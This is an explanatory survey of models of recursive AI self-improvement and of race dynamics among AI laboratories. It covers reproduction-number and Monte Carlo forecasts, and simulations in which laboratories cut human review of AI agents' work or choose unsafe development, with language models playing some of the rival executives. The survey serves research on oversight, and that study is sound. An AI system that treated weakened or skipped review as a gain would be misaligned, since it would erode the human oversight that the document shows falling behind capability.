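Epidemiologists use the same formula, ln(R)/τ, to turn a reproduction number into a growth rate, as in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*. It applies when every infection takes equally long to cause the next one. According to *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, the relationship between the reproduction number and the growth rate depends strongly on how these times vary. Likewise, ln(R)/τ is a ceiling on the loop's growth rate only if every gain takes equally long to return.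 Suppose the delay still averages half a year, but with many short waits and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The shortest possible doubling time then falls only from 1.9 to 1.7 years if R is 1.2, but from 3.8 to 2.1 months if R is 3.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes loops in AI research that take decades (for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology), months (for better pre-training) or seconds (for better scaffolds, the software around a model). The paper argues that the shortest loops would probably run out of gains quickly, since they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If the overall cycle time cannot fall below some minimum and each cycle adds a fixed percentage, growth speeds up while the cycles get shorter, then becomes a fast but steady exponential, and finally levels off. The paper suggests requiring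 laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

A laboratory might also be unable to use all the research effort it has. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. In AI research, some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they don't duplicate each other's work. Better tools for dividing and combining work let a laboratory use more research effort at once, but somebody has to develop them. If the tools improve more slowly than the AI workforce grows, an explosion could be slower or might not happen.

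In Burtsev's terms, such a ceiling limits the pace, v. It could also lower the recursive gain, a, because an improvement that only lets the laboratory run more agents adds nothing once extra agents have no useful work to do. An improvement that made each agent a better researcher could still help. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

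### How self-amplification ends

So far σ has been constant. Burtsev also lets it rise as a laboratory approaches the limit of what its current methods can achieve. If that limit is at x = 1, his reference case is:

σ = 2 / (1 − x)

At x = 0 this gives the hardening of 2 used above. With a recursive gain of 3 and a χ of 0.8, R starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 when x reaches about 0.17. Beyond that point new head starts fade, although the laboratory keeps the capability it has gained. A major scientific advance could raise the limit and immediately increase R, so progress might come in several bursts.

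Burtsev simulates this process with a half-year delay and a χ that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves. He sets x = 0.5 as the level for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and x = 0.8 as the level for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tests. The runs in the table differ only in their recursive gain. The peak values of R follow from his formulas.

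| Recursive gain (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, R never comes close to one, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R barely exceeds one and drops below it again at an x of about 0.3, well before AGI, but the run still reaches AGI 11 years early. The timeline depends on how strong the feedback is along the whole path, and it does not change suddenly when R passes one.

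The years mean little because Burtsev has no direct estimates of the recursive gain, of how fast χ rises or of how the limit approaches, and he chose their values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The first row has a 72-year gap because he assumes that research productivity falls with the square of the remaining distance to the limit. He bases the 24 years to AGI on a survey in which the median expert named 2050. Those experts probably allowed for some help from AI. If so, he counts that help twice in the runs with feedback.

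### Limits on chips and power

A laboratory might know how to build a more capable system before it has the hardware to run it. In another set of runs, Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the available supply grows by about 25% a year. He starts from the run with a recursive gain of 3. If eight times the computing power needed for AGI is available when the software is ready, hardware never causes a delay. With twice the power needed for AGI, the shortage begins between AGI and ASI and, by his formula, delays ASI by roughly four years. With three quarters of the power needed for AGI, both AGI and ASI arrive late.

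The supply might not grow that steadily. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects an extra year of waiting for each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing power.

In these runs the shortage delays deployment but doesn't change R, which assumes that research can benefit from a model the laboratory can't run. If researchers couldn't use the new model either, less of its potential gain would feed back into research, and χ and R would fall.

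### Several laboratories together

Laboratories learn from each other's papers and software and hire each other's staff, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and a gain at either one also produces a gain half as large at the other one cycle later. If the first laboratory gets a head start of 1, then after one cycle it has 0.6 and the second has 0.5, a total of 1.1. After another cycle they have about 0.6 each, a total of 1.21. The combined head start grows by 10% per cycle, although it would have faded in either laboratory alone.

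For any number of laboratories, Burtsev takes the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of these strengths as the network's reproduction number. For the two laboratories, the break-even strength of exchange is 0.4. Assessing each company separately could miss the danger, because every company could truthfully report an R below one while the R for the industry as a whole is above one. Davidson and colleagues use a similar method for linked fields of research. In their simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors.

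Burtsev compares three such networks. In the first, closed laboratories have strong internal feedback but exchange little. The first laboratory to reach AGI does so after 10.4 years and reaches ASI 6.1 years later. In the second, an open network, each laboratory's own R is below one and research effort is 20% lower, but the laboratories exchange a lot. AGI takes 9.8 years and ASI another 2.8. In the third, global blocs compete, effort is 20% above the reference level, and exchange is weaker and lopsided. This network reaches AGI soonest, after 9.0 years, but takes another 4.4 years to reach ASI.

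The three networks differ in delay as well as openness, with delays ranging from 0.3 years for the closed laboratories to one year for the blocs, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from openness alone. The modelled laboratories also can't react to each other, for example by racing or by keeping a discovery secret.

### Which changes affect the feedback?

The model is most useful for separating measures that make research faster from measures that change whether gains amplify.

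| Change | Effect on R | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| More staff, money or computing power, used in the same way | None | Progress speeds up, and head starts change faster, up to the limit set by the delay |
| AI that contributes more to research | Rises, through a | Progress speeds up after the delay |
| More efficient testing and integration | Rises, through χ | Progress speeds up after the delay |
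| Shorter development cycles | None | Gains return sooner, and the limit on amplification rises |
| A new research approach with more room for improvement | Rises, through σ | Progress speeds up |
| More exchange between laboratories | Rises for the network | Progress speeds up where the gains arrive |
| More data centres and electricity | None directly | Laboratories can deploy more of the capability they have developed |

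Most real measures belong in more than one row of the table. Burtsev acknowledges that extra computing power can also raise χ or a, or shorten the delay, for instance if a laboratory uses it to test more of its agents' ideas. Extra staff don't change R at a given level of capability, but they help the laboratory reach the next level sooner, where R may be different.

### What slower review does

Human review affects both χ and τ. If reviewers take longer but approve the same work, only the delay changes. In the example with an R of 1.2, raising the delay from six months to a year doubles the shortest possible doubling time of a head start, from 1.9 to 3.8 years. At the slow baseline pace, the same change lengthens the doubling time only from about 44 years to 46. Slower review therefore slows a fast loop much more than a slow one, but it can't bring R below one, however long the delay.

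Review that stops more work can bring R below one. With a recursive gain of 3 and a hardening of 2, this happens when χ, the share of the potential gain that gets through, is less than two thirds. But stricter review can also raise χ, because a reviewer may catch a faulty result before it ruins a training run.

Burtsev notes that χ may also depend on how much work there is, since human review can become a bottleneck as output grows. A company could remove that bottleneck by hiring more reviewers or by skipping review. Both look like improvements in the model because they raise χ and shorten the delay. Like the elasticity model, the model leaves out control, and it has no variable for whether the successor is safe. It also treats blocking a dangerous change the same as blocking a harmless one if both would have raised capability equally.

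Li and colleagues model oversight with a separate equation. Part of the AI workforce does research on oversight, which, like capability research, gets harder as it advances. In one example, the laboratory moves a growing share of its AI workforce to oversight, just enough to slow capability growth from explosive to exponential. Nearly the whole workforce ends up working on oversight, but oversight still falls further behind capability because, in this example, it meets diminishing returns sooner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of oversight to capability is only a rough stand-in for safety. They suggest measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget.

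## What do simulations say about how fast and how far the loop would run?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current feedback. Two studies from the research organisation Forethought cover what would happen once AI does all the work of AI research, if the number of chips then stayed fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examine whether progress would accelerate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast and how far progress would go, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random over many runs.

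Both studies use "software" to mean everything that improves AI except more computing power, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half. The doubling after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into eight months.

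If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the waits are 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up whenever a doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The parameter r measures this. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the work that researchers have done in the field so far. (It plays the same role as the recursive reproduction number in Burtsev's model and is unrelated to the baseline productivity that he calls r.) One doubling of software therefore multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Since the workforce has also doubled, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before is:

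2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the ideal series ends after about nine months. With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, and the series never ends.

In reality the first series would stop, because software cannot improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve on those chips. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to one after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress then slows. They acknowledge that r could fall much sooner, or hold up until software is close to the limit.

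In one of Forethought's examples, the AI can already replace every researcher and software's first doubling takes a month. Even with an r of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

Steady exponential growth requires an r of exactly one, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress near that rate by restricting research when progress feels too fast and easing the restrictions when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Their equations don't include this form of human control over the loop.

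### Where the value of r comes from

Human research provides evidence about r because it shows how much progress a given growth in effort has produced. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson estimate an r of roughly 1 to 4 for AI software today, and lower this to 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing.

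Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it five times.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| Developers can use efficiency gains to train more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
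| Returns get worse before AI research is fully automated | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions cancel out. For instance, the step from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two estimates of how fast image recognition became more efficient, one of which held performance fixed. Without that step, the same method would give a final r of about 2.1. To allow for errors like this, Davidson and Houlden use a range from a third of their estimate to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. They base their claim that progress would probably accelerate on the fact that about 58% of their random draws from this range are above one.

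### The Monte Carlo simulation

The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. From then on, nobody pauses the work to understand what the AI systems have done, check that it is safe or assess legal risks, so the results can't show how much those checks would have slowed the company down.

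Four inputs vary from run to run.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' estimates and a simple growth model |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Image-recognition data with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, and guesswork |
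| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values, with little direct evidence |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because research also needs experiments and many researchers working at once hinder each other. Five AI researchers, asked directly, estimated on average that software progress would speed up tenfold. Their estimates of the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple growth model gives about 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements by then.

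To estimate the distance to the limit, Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first such system takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. Human learning is itself far from ideal, because people spend little of their lives studying what their job requires and the brain has to work within biological constraints. They multiply rough guesses for such factors and get a possible gain of between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold (6 to 16 factors of ten). They single out this input as especially uncertain. At recent rates, AI progress is worth about one factor of ten a year.

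The last input, p, changes the arithmetic of the toy case. There, twice as many researchers worked twice as fast. With a p of 0.3, doubling the research labour raises the pace by only 23%. The ratio of successive doubling times becomes:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, compared with 11% in the toy case. The ideal series would end after about 29 times the first doubling time. A low p makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual but doesn't change which one happens.

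### Which input moves the result most

Davidson and Houlden report how often a simulation run fits several years of AI progress, measured at recent rates, into a short period. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Since they assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, fitting three years of overall progress into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

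They vary the inputs one at a time but do not rank them. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how often the initial speed-up would be enough by itself if research kept that pace throughout and never approached a limit.

| Progress compressed | Simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
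| 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The initial speed-up alone almost reproduces the study's one-year results, because runs that slow down and runs that accelerate roughly cancel out. The study's best-known result, a roughly 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, therefore depends mostly on a guess about the size of that speed-up. The feedback loop matters much more for short bursts. Ten years of progress in four months would need software to improve 60 times as fast as it has recently, and no initial speed-up in the study's range is that large.

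In any single run, though, r probably matters most. With the other inputs at their medians, an r of 0.4 gives about one year of progress in the first year, no faster than today. With an r of 3.6, the ideal series would end in under three months, and only the limit would stop progress.

The results hold up fairly well when Davidson and Houlden change the model's structure. In one variant, the company has to train each new model from scratch and uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training runs. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes. In another, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the rise comes from that variant's higher values of r and of the distance to the limit. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation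 and put little faith in the exact numbers.

### A model that starts from today

By contrast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts before full automation and lets computing power grow. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The model splits research skill into coding, which determines how quickly a laboratory can carry out experiments, and research taste, which is the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results.

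The simulated future has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all coding. The date for this comes from extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI systems can complete with a given reliability. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers, and people are no longer needed. In the third, AI advances from there towards superintelligence.

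Separating coding from research taste changes what drives the acceleration. Once coding is automated, faster coding helps less and less because agents have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up research even when chips are scarce. Progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This condition resembles an r above one, with the quality of decisions in place of the number of researchers. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the condition holds in 38% of runs.

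With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows full coding automation within one year and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

The date of the first stage depends heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Its author doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. More direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up researchers, would probably give a narrower range.

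The forecasters have changed their dates a lot. Their December 2025 model put full coding automation in about 2032, three to five years later than their previous model had, mainly because they expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In November 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. Zvi's blog post on the update, *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying that his median for an AI that matches the best human researchers had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow the work down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

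METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had earlier given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR found. Zvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These dates moved by several years after one report, much of whose evidence is redacted, so they will probably move again.

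### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Both models depend on what happens when a laboratory has far more researchers but no more chips. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity function. If research labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C) start out equally important, the research input, E, is:

E = (½L^k + ½C^k)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1/s

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When s is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. When s is one, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. When s is above one, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce computing power. The table shows how the research input changes if labour grows 900-fold and computing power stays the same.

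| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Growth in research input | Growth with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | No ceiling |
| 2 | 240-fold | No ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden set s to one. If s is below one, each addition to the AI workforce helps less than the last, and the feedback eventually fades however clever the researchers are. If s is 0.5, a 900-fold increase in labour achieves almost all of the possible gain. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of s are too inconclusive to show whether the feedback would fade in this way.

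Other, indirect evidence comes from interviews for *AI 2027*, in which researchers thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. This suggests they could work around a shortage, but full automation would cut chips per researcher much further, by a factor of 900.

Eth and Davidson argue that better software would partly make up for a shortage of computing power, because experiments would need less of it. If an algorithm let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Laboratories could also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the result was clear, or concentrate on methods that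 need few chips, such as prompting.

These arguments work only if small experiments are informative enough. If the important discoveries come from experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, more efficient algorithms don't help much, because the biggest runs use all the available computing power. The question is hard to settle with historical data because the supply of chips was growing the whole time.

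The evidence from Anthropic has the same weakness, and outsiders can't check it. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish gives commercial reasons for the redactions and adds that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

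### The sceptical case

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil doubt that an acceleration driven by software alone would last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for at least several factors of ten. The futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, 9% per point against a threshold of 15%, implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two. These estimates differ widely even though everyone making them expects diminishing returns, which shows how little the current data constrain the feedback.

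Naam begins his case with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, the company's models reached 80% success without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Based on benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from that period, to handle tasks of about four hours. *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. In November, Naam added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap had widened between June and October.

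This is good evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks can overstate progress on real work, although Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The evidence mainly concerns when full automation will arrive. Forethought's r describes what happens afterwards, and results on today's short tasks provide little evidence about it.

His argument from diminishing returns does bear on r. He argues that each gain in capability yields a smaller speed-up and that further progress needs ever more chips and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more. In their model, ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

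The modellers already accept that research gets harder, and progress in the toy case accelerates anyway. Rising difficulty counts against an explosion only if it outpaces the growth in research capacity. Growing budgets also don't show what would happen at a fully automated laboratory, where better software would increase the research workforce without more chips.

Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report, which Kokotajlo and Lifland regard as the strongest evidence for their side, has since weakened that point. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, which fits Naam's view that the tools still need skilled people.

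Naam's objection about large groups of agents may be the most damaging to the simulations. In October, he argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds much less to the agents' ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from extra agents shrink far more quickly than models of an intelligence explosion assume, and may stop altogether.

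In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, this would appear to affect only p, and so only the speed of the process. They draw p and r independently. But both depend on how well researchers work in parallel:

p = λα and r = λα / β

Here λ measures the returns to parallel work, α measures the importance of labour relative to computing power, and β measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The median inputs correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. If λ for AI agents were 0.3 and the other values stayed the same, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down.

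Davidson and Houlden defend their method by arguing that the evidence is about r itself. If r is known and parallel work turns out to be less productive, then β must be lower too. This is reasonable for human researchers, since the data come from them, but AI agents might duplicate each other's work more than people do and still find new ideas just as hard to come by. Better software can also make each agent more capable, which would avoid some of the problem. Testing ever larger groups of agents, as Trammell proposes, would help show how much r should change.

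## What can agent-based simulation add?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation and METR's simpler timelines model can't show one laboratory reacting to another, because neither contains a second laboratory. An agent-based simulation can, because it gives each actor its own state and decision rule and computes what follows from their interaction. ("Agent" here means any simulated actor, such as a laboratory or a regulator, and not necessarily an AI agent.)

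### How such a simulation works

The modeller first chooses the actors, for instance three laboratories. Each has a state, the facts about it that can change, such as how capable its models are and how strictly it reviews its research. A decision rule determines what an actor does next based on what it observes. Actors interact when one's choice changes what another can see or do, for example when a new release reveals how far ahead the leader is. A schedule sets when each actor acts. If all the laboratories choose at once, none can respond until the next round, but if they take turns, the last one already knows what the others did. Most simulations include some chance, so the modeller runs them many times, as in a Monte Carlo simulation.

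In older simulations the decision rule is a line of code, such as "cut review if more than 5% behind". *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of AI adoption, describes a newer approach in which a language model interprets the situation, uses a memory of earlier events and picks the action.

An equation for the average laboratory leaves out much of what happens in a race. Some laboratories are ahead of others, and they copy each other. They may ignore a small gap but react sharply to a larger one, or drop a rule under pressure. In Burtsev's model, linked laboratories can amplify each other's gains but never change their behaviour in response. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which models average developers, regulators and users, suggests using agent-based models to study what averaging leaves out.

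### Three laboratories

In this made-up example, laboratories A, B and C start with research capabilities of 10, 9 and 8. A laboratory improves by 10% a round if it reviews all of its AI agents' work, and by 15% if it reviews less. Before each round, any laboratory more than 5% behind the leader permanently reduces its review.

B starts 10% behind and C 20% behind, so both cut review immediately. A is in the lead and doesn't.

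| After round | A | B | C | A's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Leads |
| 1 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 9.2 | Leads |
| 2 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 10.6 | Leads |
| 3 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 3% behind |
| 4 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 7% behind |

After four rounds, A is 7% behind B and cuts review too. From then on, all three improve at 15% and the gaps stop changing. C has given up full review but is still last.

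With a trigger of 25%, nobody ever cuts review. C's 20% gap is too small to set it off, and the gap stays the same because everyone improves at 10%. The outcome changes abruptly between triggers of 19% and 20%. At 19%, C cuts review at once and overtakes the others, B follows after eight rounds, and A follows after ten. At 20%, all three keep full review forever.

The result depends just as much on the cuts being permanent. If the trigger is again 5% but a laboratory restores full review once it is within 5% of the leader, B restores it after two rounds and C after four, while A stays ahead and never cuts review. Every laboratory then ends with full review, whereas in the first version they had all reduced it after four rounds.

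Chance can also start the process. Three identical laboratories would all keep full review under the original rule. But if one improves by 4% instead of 10% in a single bad round, it falls 5.5% behind and cuts review. Three rounds later, the other two do the same. Modellers repeat their runs because a single run without bad luck would have made this race look safe.

All of this assumes that less review means faster progress. If unreviewed mistakes slowed a laboratory down, B and C would fall further behind, and A would have no reason to follow them.

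### When a safety requirement speeds up the race

The example assumes a rule for when a laboratory cuts corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead derives laboratories' behaviour from their incentives. It uses a mathematically solved game, not an agent-based simulation, to find an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no laboratory would gain by changing only its own.

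Three simulated laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

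A month of delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard (a measure of danger that reaches 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%). A laboratory accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories (3), r is the monthly loss from waiting (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). The first term multiplies the loss from waiting by three because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. The second term is what a laboratory takes from its rivals by arriving sooner. The terms sum to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, 0.25% would be enough, because one of them would win the prize anyway.

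The racing laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, nearly a halt, which lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

Gan then raises the share of computing power that every laboratory must spend on safety from 5% to 25%. The laboratories respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, and by Gan's formula they finish in about 16 months. The risk falls, but only to 53.6%. In a related calculation, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed pace. But safer development makes delay less worthwhile, so the laboratories speed up and the risk ends at 66%.

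Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, would lower the risk without slowing the race. The size of the offset is doubtful, though. At 25% safety and 75% research, the laboratories have nothing left for customers. This doesn't reduce their payoff, because the model leaves customer revenue out of it. A real laboratory needs that revenue, so it would probably offset less.

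The other numbers are illustrative too. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% on research and then picks the value of κ that produces that share. If κ were half as large, they would spend 8% and the risk would be 49%. Each laboratory also chooses its research share once and keeps it for the whole race, so none can react to falling behind.

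### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people react by pairing online participants as rival companies. It analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units but could lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

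The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about equally often under the 60% and 90% maximums, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that a lead made the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

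The evidence that people copy each other is better. When two players were level and both had been playing Safe, one player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other had switched. In the three-laboratory example, a leader that copied its rivals would cut review in the second round, before anyone had overtaken it. Even this evidence shows only an association, and the experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival.

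Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players imitate successful strategies. Two of the strategies never change, one always Safe and one always Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move but differ in whether they open with Safe or Unsafe. The probability that a player switches to another player's strategy is:

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff advantage))

The parameter β sets how strongly a strategy's success leads agents to copy it. If another strategy earns 50 units more than an agent's own, the agent is almost certain to switch when β is 2, but has a 62% chance of switching when β is 0.01.

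With a β of 2, the copiers that open with Unsafe dominate under the 60% maximum, and the copiers that open with Safe dominate under the 90% maximum. Two copiers of the same type keep repeating their opening move, so the model predicts that behaviour switches almost entirely from Unsafe to Safe between the two maximums. The experiment found no difference between them. The model fits the data much better with a β of 0.01 and more random changes of strategy, but this is weak support for the model because it requires adjusting two parameters to match three averages.

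### Language models as laboratories

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Theirs is the only agent-based simulation among the three race studies, with a language model in place of each actor's decision rule. They compared 420 sequences of choices from seven models with 340 from the human experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was close to people's, but its sequences of choices were less similar. Pham and colleagues compared all the sequences with eleven common patterns, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fit none of them. People's sequences covered all eleven patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

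The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious or fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The person who writes the prompt can therefore make a simulation of this kind produce almost any level of recklessness.

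In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time. In Gan's game, by contrast, adding a fourth laboratory raises the share of computing power used for research from 50% to the maximum of 95%. The comparison is loose because adding players also changed the payoffs in the language-model races.

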